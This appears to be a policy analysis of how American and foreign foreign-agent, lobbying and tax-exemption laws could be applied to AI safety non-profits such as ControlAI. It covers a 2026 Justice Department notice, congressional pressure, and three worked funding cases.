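The findings prove that people in China tried to influence the American debate, but not that the opposition came from China, since the users were copying complaints that Americans were already making. OpenAI did not link either campaign to an American non-profit, and a fake account run from China is not evidence that a group in Virginia or California is a foreign agent. Neither campaign concerned the catastrophic risks that AI safety groups study.

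Jason Smith, who chairs the House Ways and Means Committee, has made a more direct accusation, saying that investigators had "tracked down Chinese money" in non-profits that organise protests against data centres, according to NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*. If Smith published evidence that the money came from the Chinese state, the case for disclosure would be much stronger, but prosecutors would still have to prove that the groups acted as agents.

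### The Justice Department notice of 16 September

On 16 September 2026 the Justice Department issued a notice reminding the public that people who act in the United States for a foreign government or another foreign principal may have to register. The notice covered FARA and Section 951, the related criminal law on agents of foreign governments, and created no new duties. The department said that both laws apply to citizens and non-citizens and that violations can bring up to five years in prison.

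The department also promised not to "inhibit anyone's constitutionally protected right to free speech and free expression", according to Ritz Herald. It added that political associations, activities or beliefs would not "illegitimately" influence its decisions. The word "illegitimately" weakens the promise because it leaves the department to judge when such influence is legitimate.

The passage on protests is the most controversial. The department warned that people who take part in public activities as agents of a foreign power, including demonstrations intended to advance that power's propaganda or other goals, may have to register or notify the authorities. Elsewhere, in a passage that Mondaq reproduces, the department wrote that the laws help stop foreign governments from covertly influencing public debate, encouraging sedition or interfering with official proceedings.

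The journalist Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, read the notice as a threat to opponents of AI. He conceded that the notice identified no protests, but noted that it came two days after Trump began posting about a conspiracy against AI. He also quoted a later post in which Trump promised to look for "BAD" using the existing criminal and civil justice system. Klippenstein's suspicion is more plausible because Cotton and Gooden had both asked the department to consider FARA.

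But Klippenstein told readers that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public must notify the government. He left out the most important condition: the notice applies only to people who do so as agents. Without that condition, American law would resemble Russia's influence test, and someone who opposed a data centre for local reasons could break the law because China also opposed it. The notice did not remove this condition from FARA.

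The notice has other plausible explanations. Federal authorities had subpoenaed the commentator Hasan Piker and CodePink's co-founder Medea Benjamin over trips to Cuba, according to a headline in Fox News' *Trump flips script on left, maneuvers to use foreign influence law*. The article describes a wider effort to use foreign-influence laws against left-wing networks. Lawyers writing in Mondaq's *FARA's Future* connect the notice with planned changes to FARA's rules and with continuing cases against people accused of acting for foreign governments. The department may have had opponents of AI in mind, among others, but the wording does not show that it aimed the notice at them.

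The notice could still discourage lawful protest. In August, before the department issued it, ScheerPost's *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms* (2026) warned that critics of AI might censor themselves for fear of "being labeled foreign agents or their pawns". The article did not show that anyone had done so, but the concern is reasonable because few protesters know how courts interpret "agent". Those who read only Klippenstein's summary would have even more reason not to protest.

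### Tax status as another way to penalise groups

On 8 April 2026, Smith and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, asked the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to examine tax-exempt groups with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Chairmen Smith, Moolenaar Call on IRS to Examine CCP-Linked Organizations* (2026) suggests that the groups' political activity may have violated the terms of their tax exemptions.

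By 23 September the two chairmen had extended their campaign to the dispute over data centres. *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026) reports their allegation that the party was using tax-exempt groups and social media against American AI infrastructure. The chairmen urged the IRS to investigate.

Smith has also called on Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to revoke the groups' tax exemptions. In response, a Treasury spokesperson told NOTUS that tax-exempt status "is not a shield for foreign influence". Losing that status would hurt most charities because American donors could no longer deduct their gifts. The IRS could revoke the status by showing that a group had broken the tax rules, without proving that it was a foreign agent. A group with a strong defence under FARA might therefore still lose much of its funding.

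Such cases may be politically selective. The New York Post reported that senior Treasury officials planned to target left-leaning organisations in general, partly with the midterm elections in mind. A letter of 2 September on the Senate Finance Committee website (2026) objects to the reported plan. If the reports are accurate, a group's politics could matter more than the source of its money.

### Enforcement after the letters

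The Justice Department does not disclose FARA investigations, so it is unclear whether any of these requests has led to one. The grand jury inquiry into Singham's funding and the subpoenas over travel to Cuba do not depend on a claim that AI safety research serves a foreign principal.

On 23 November, Bowman and Ginsburg wrote that the 2025 limits on criminal cases had left many companies and non-profits wondering whether the period of heightened FARA enforcement was over. The September notice had not made the department's intentions clear. An AI safety group deciding whether to accept a foreign grant could not assume that the limits would last, and could not find out from the FARA Unit whether someone had already reported the group.

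## Applying the laws to AI safety groups: three worked cases

Two of the three cases below are invented. The other uses public facts about ControlAI, a London campaign group that wants governments to ban superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. All three are analysis, not legal advice.

### How AI safety money crosses borders

AI safety groups rely heavily on a small number of wealthy donors and foundations, many of them in another country. Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has funded GovAI in Britain as well as many American groups. In *Conflict of Interest*, GovAI describes its funders as philanthropic organisations. The Brussels think tank CFG says in *Our Funding* that it started with money from two foundations and does not accept primary funding from governments or companies. That policy would help CFG stay outside a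 law about foreign governments, but a law that tests for foreign funding treats a foreign foundation the same as a foreign ministry.

American AI safety groups also receive money from abroad. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype, has supported AI safety groups for more than a decade. Ji (2026), a newsletter writer hostile to these groups, cites an unofficial tracker that lists 87 gifts from Tallinn, worth about $38 million, to 34 recipients since 2012. Four American organisations together received about $15 million of that: the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Alignment Research Center, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Redwood Research.

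Tallinn also supports ControlAI, according to passages that Ji quotes from Wired and the Guardian, though neither gives an amount. ControlAI's London company in turn funds its American arm. The American arm registered in January 2026 to lobby the German parliament, and its entry in the lobby register of the Bundestag (2026) shows gifts of between €110,001 and €120,000 from February to December 2025. More than 91% of that came from one donor, Secure Future Research, which gave an amount in the same range. Ji reports from British company records that this is the registered name of ControlAI's London company.

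The German register does not show who funded the London company. But it gave the public more information than the British accounts, which Ji found contain no details of income or funders, and it did so without a "foreign" label.

Groups outside the United States are more exposed to a funding test because so many of the field's large donors are American. If Coefficient Giving funds the same project in Boston and in Berlin, only the Berlin group has foreign money. The Berlin group would also find it harder to replace the grant with money from domestic donors. An American group with mostly domestic donors faces little risk from such a test unless the law sets no minimum amount, in which case one small foreign gift could trigger it.

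Under a control test, where the donor is based matters less. The Berlin group can take all its money from California and not be covered by the law if nobody in California directs its work. An American group can be covered even if it has only one small foreign contract.

### Case 1: the American arm of a London campaign group

ControlAI operates in Britain as a company limited by guarantee and in the United States as a non-profit under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, a status that lets it lobby much more than a charity can. On its *About Us* page, ControlAI presents a single team under its founder and chief executive, Andrea Miotti, and says it wrote draft bills for both countries.

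The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI had drafted it with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Five days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Washington. Perrigo's TIME article *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), which Ji quotes, reported that ControlAI wrote the British bill and consulted on the American one. Wired reported that ControlAI's American division, headed by Connor Leahy, had "provided input".

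Sanders does not seem to have simply adopted ControlAI's text. Miotti wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that ControlAI had shared a draft with congressional offices of both parties, and that it would ban superintelligence while letting other AI development continue. Besides banning superintelligence, the Sanders bill would pause advanced AI development until a regulator has set safety rules, according to his Senate office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

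**Is the American arm an agent?** The British company is a foreign principal under FARA because it is based abroad, and sending a draft bill to Congress is political activity. The American arm would have to register if it does this work at the order or request of the British company, or under its direction or control, unless an exemption applies.

Several public facts suggest control. The British company supplied nearly all the gifts that the American arm declared for 2025. Miotti runs the organisation as a whole, is one of two people who control the British company, and is the only lobbyist named in the American arm's German entry. He also describes the lobbying of Congress as the work of "my non-profit ControlAI", without distinguishing between the two bodies.

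Other facts suggest that the American arm is independent. The money from London was an unearmarked gift for general activities, not payment for lobbying on a bill. The American arm has its own director, Leahy. In the German register it states that it lobbies only in its own interest, unlike a freelance consultant who registered there to lobby on its behalf. That statement does not bind American officials, but it is consistent with the group making its own decisions.

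The similarity of the British and American bills is weak evidence of agency, since shared aims did not prove agency in the Du Bois case. The pipeline from London to Congress that Ji (2026) describes in *The Eight-Year Influence Operation* does not prove it either. Ji concedes that his thesis does not require anyone to have secretly coordinated, but a FARA case requires proof of an agency relationship, whether secret or open.

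The deciding facts are mostly internal to ControlAI:

- Who appoints the American arm's directors, and who can dismiss Leahy?
- Who chose the text that went to congressional offices?
- Could the American arm turn down a request from London and keep its funding?
- Who has paid for its work since the end of 2025?

If the London office sets the policy and the Washington office carries it out, the American arm probably meets the control test. If American directors choose their own campaigns and treat the London office as one donor and partner, it probably does not. On the public facts alone, the case for agency is stronger than for an ordinary grantee, because the American arm shares a chief executive with its main funder and few grantees do.

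If foreign money still pays for most of the arm's work, the clause on intermediaries could also cover any publicist it hires.

**Does an exemption apply?** The academic exemption would not help, because ControlAI's American arm lobbies. The exemption for activities that do not mainly serve a foreign interest is more promising. ControlAI argues that superintelligence could kill everyone, including Americans. The American bill would also regulate companies in the United States. But the Justice Department rejected the fossil fuel lobbyist's similar claim of worldwide benefit in 2024, so the arm would do better to show that its work addresses harm to Americans.

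Ji also argues that the American bill would benefit Anthropic, an American AI company. Tallinn led an early funding round in Anthropic and is an observer on its board. If Ji were right, this would weaken a FARA complaint, because an American company's commercial advantage is not a foreign interest. It is also hard to see how the bill would benefit Anthropic, since it would pause advanced AI development, which is the company's business.

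The lobbying exemption fits best if ControlAI's American arm has registered under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Control AI* lists two lobbyists on a filing with ControlAI as the client, but the bills were about deepfakes. An old filing by outside lobbyists would not cover the arm's own staff when they promote a ban on superintelligence, so the arm would need a current registration for that work.

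This exemption fails if a foreign government is the main beneficiary. There is good evidence that the British government isn't the main beneficiary here. Sobel's bill is a private member's bill without government backing, and the government recently rejected even a "kill switch" for AI emergencies, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. A group trying to change a government's policy is unlikely to be secretly acting for it.

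So the American arm might well be an agent, but it could avoid FARA registration if it has registered its lobbying properly. Prosecution would be unlikely in any case under the 2025 limits on criminal charges, since no foreign government appears to be involved.

### Case 2: a European NGO with an American funder

Suppose an NGO with a budget of €500,000 studies AI risks and advises legislators. An American foundation gives it €350,000, or 70%, as general support. The other €150,000 comes from people and companies in the NGO's own country who have no foreign income. The table applies each rule as if the NGO worked in a country with that rule.

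| Rule | Is the NGO covered? | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary 2017: HUF 7.2 million (about €24,000) a year from abroad | Yes, at almost 15 times the threshold | Cutting foreign income below €24,000 |
| Georgia 2024: more than 20% of income from abroad | Yes | Raising €1.25 million more at home, or cutting the American grant to €37,500 |
| Proposed EU register: paid lobbying for a non-EU government | No | Accepting government money from outside the EU to influence policy |

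Hungary's Act, since repealed, would have required the NGO to name the foundation in its yearly report. The NGO would also have had to put the same foreign-support label on its technical papers about testing AI models as on its campaign leaflets.

Georgia's rule depends on the share of the NGO's income that comes from abroad, so if a local donor stopped giving, that share would rise without any new foreign money. Registration would subject the NGO to regular inspections, but the rules on the grant itself would be a bigger problem. The foundation would need government consent to make the grant, and NGO staff who accepted it without consent would risk prison.

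The proposed EU register would not cover the NGO, because a private foundation spending its own money is not a government. The NGO would have to register if the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, paid it €25,000 to persuade members of the European Parliament to adopt a British testing standard. The contract would equal only 5% of the NGO's present budget, but it would be payment from a non-EU government for influencing policy. The same sum for laboratory work unconnected to lobbying would not require the NGO to register.

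If an EU government revived the Hungarian rules, the NGO could cite C-78/18, the 2020 judgment against Hungary, and ask a national court to set the rules aside. Its American grant would have weaker protection than a grant from France, though, and the ruling on donors' privacy would do little to keep the foundation's name out of a report.

The judgment also leaves room for a law aimed at organisations with significant influence on public life, and these could include a small AI safety group. An Effective Altruism Forum post co-written by lgonza reports that ControlAI, with about three full-time policy advisers for Britain, won the support of 125 British parliamentarians in sixteen months. The post's writers belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. A government could cite the same figures to argue that a group with a modest budget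 should disclose its main funders.

If such a law covered domestic and foreign donors equally, the NGO would have little basis for claiming discrimination, though it could still rely on the European Convention on Human Rights. In Georgia it could rely only on the Convention, because EU law does not apply there.

### Case 3: a researcher with a foreign travel grant

In one hypothetical case, a computer scientist lives in Kazan, under Russia's 2022 foreign-agent law. A British institute pays €900 for her flight and hotel so that she can attend a workshop on testing AI models. She comes home and posts a summary on her public social media channel. Nobody at the institute asked her to write it.

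She now meets both parts of the definition of a foreign agent. The ticket and hotel are foreign support, and her public post meets the second part even though it is purely technical and was her own idea.

Refusing the money would not make her safe. Training at the workshop could count as methodological help even if she paid for her own flight. If she watched it online for free and changed her mind about something, an official could call that foreign influence by persuasion. She could avoid the ground that covers public posts by publishing nothing, but that would defeat much of the purpose of her research.

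Designation would probably end her academic career, since she could no longer teach or receive state funding. Her university might avoid working with her even where the law allowed it.

The researcher could face a greater risk if prosecutors later declared the institute undesirable. She could then commit an offence by joining another of its events, including an online seminar, or by sharing its work, even if she had never been designated a foreign agent.

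Most researchers in her position would never hear from the ministry. Officials add a few hundred names to the register each year, while far more people have foreign contacts and public accounts. Their published reasons suggest that criticism of the government and ties to people already on the register matter more than a trip abroad. But the trip gives officials a legal ground to list her if she later criticises, say, the army's use of autonomous weapons.

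Under FARA, the same trip would not make an American researcher an agent, because the institute did not direct her post, and learning from foreigners or agreeing with them is not agency. She could become an agent if the institute paid her to return home and promote its policy to members of Congress. Hungary's 2017 Act would not have covered her either, because it applied to associations and foundations.

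### Which routes are most likely to cause harm

In the United States, an AI safety group is most likely to face an investigation without charges. The next most likely outcome is a wider reading of FARA, then loss of tax status, then a new statute. The less likely outcomes are generally more severe, since a statute could affect every foreign-funded group at once. No dataset gives probabilities for these outcomes, so the ranking is a judgement based on the cases so far.

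**An investigation without charges.** Officials can question a group without proving that it is a foreign agent, and Cruz's letter about GovAI shows that politicians will request an inquiry into an AI safety group. A small group has few staff to respond. According to the post co-written with lgonza, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices with the equivalent of about 1.2 full-time employees. If one person had to spend months collecting emails for investigators, most of that work would stop.

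Publicity about the Sanders bill shows how pressure for an inquiry can build. On 14 September 2026 Ji wrote on social media that the bill "was drafted in London". RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) repeated the claim the same day. The next day, Townhall's *You Won't Believe Where Bernie Sanders’ Anti-AI Bill Was Actually Written* (2026) asked who was really shaping American AI policy. On 9 November, after the claim had circulated for eight weeks, Ji corrected himself and acknowledged that ControlAI had only consulted on the American bill.

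Ji also complained, fairly, that neither sponsor's press material disclosed who had written or advised on the text, although Sobel thanked ControlAI in the Commons. According to Ji, ControlAI's website names no funders. Voluntary disclosure would have made the story much less appealing.

No AI safety group appears to have reported a FARA investigation in the two years since Cruz's letter, which is evidence against this route. Most of the later requests concerned China and data centres. A group with clear records of who chose its projects could answer an inquiry fairly quickly, though it would still have to pay lawyers.

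**A wider reading of an existing law.** Without new legislation, officials could start treating a foreign grant with milestones and progress reports as direction by the funder, as 19 state attorneys general urged them to do with climate groups. A 2021 advisory opinion already took a step toward this reading, and officials could use Cruz's altered quotation of FARA to argue for a funding test. ControlAI's shared leadership would make it an easier target than a group with an ordinary foundation grant.

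However, courts have required more than shared aims, and in its own guidance the department looks for some power or obligation behind a request. A broad reading would also cover universities, churches and conservative think tanks with foreign donors, which gives both political parties a reason to resist it. The main danger is that a group registers or returns a grant after a warning letter, so no court ever rules on the broad reading.

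**Loss of tax status.** The Internal Revenue Service can revoke a charity's tax-exempt status without proving that the charity acted as a foreign agent. Two committee chairmen have already asked it to examine groups with alleged links to China. If a charity lost its status, its donors could no longer deduct their gifts, and it would probably lose some foundation grants.

But the IRS would have to find a breach of the tax rules, and taking money from a British or Estonian donor is not one. Lobbying is a more plausible ground, since charities may do only a limited amount of it. Research charities that do some lobbying therefore have more to lose than 501(c)(4) campaign groups like ControlAI's American arm, which may lobby freely and whose donors generally get no deduction anyway.

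**A new statute.** Congress could pass a law based on foreign funding instead of foreign control. It would cover a group that received a large gift from Jaan Tallinn, whatever the group's directors decided. House committees have already approved bills on foreign money in non-profits. Campaigners for new laws can cite a large total of foreign donations and, in AI policy, the British link to the Sanders bill.

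It ranks last in the United States because a bill has to pass both houses, and the 2024 bills did not. A law that labelled or restricted speakers for taking foreign money would also face a serious First Amendment challenge. A law that only required reporting would be easier to pass and to defend in court, and would do less harm if it applied to domestic donors too.

Elsewhere, in countries where one party can pass a law quickly and courts offer little protection, a new statute is probably the greatest danger. A law on foreign funding can easily cover these groups because they receive American money, and governments can copy a neighbouring country's law. In 2024, Georgia required groups that received more than 20% of their funding from abroad to register. In March 2026, it introduced prison terms for accepting unapproved grants.
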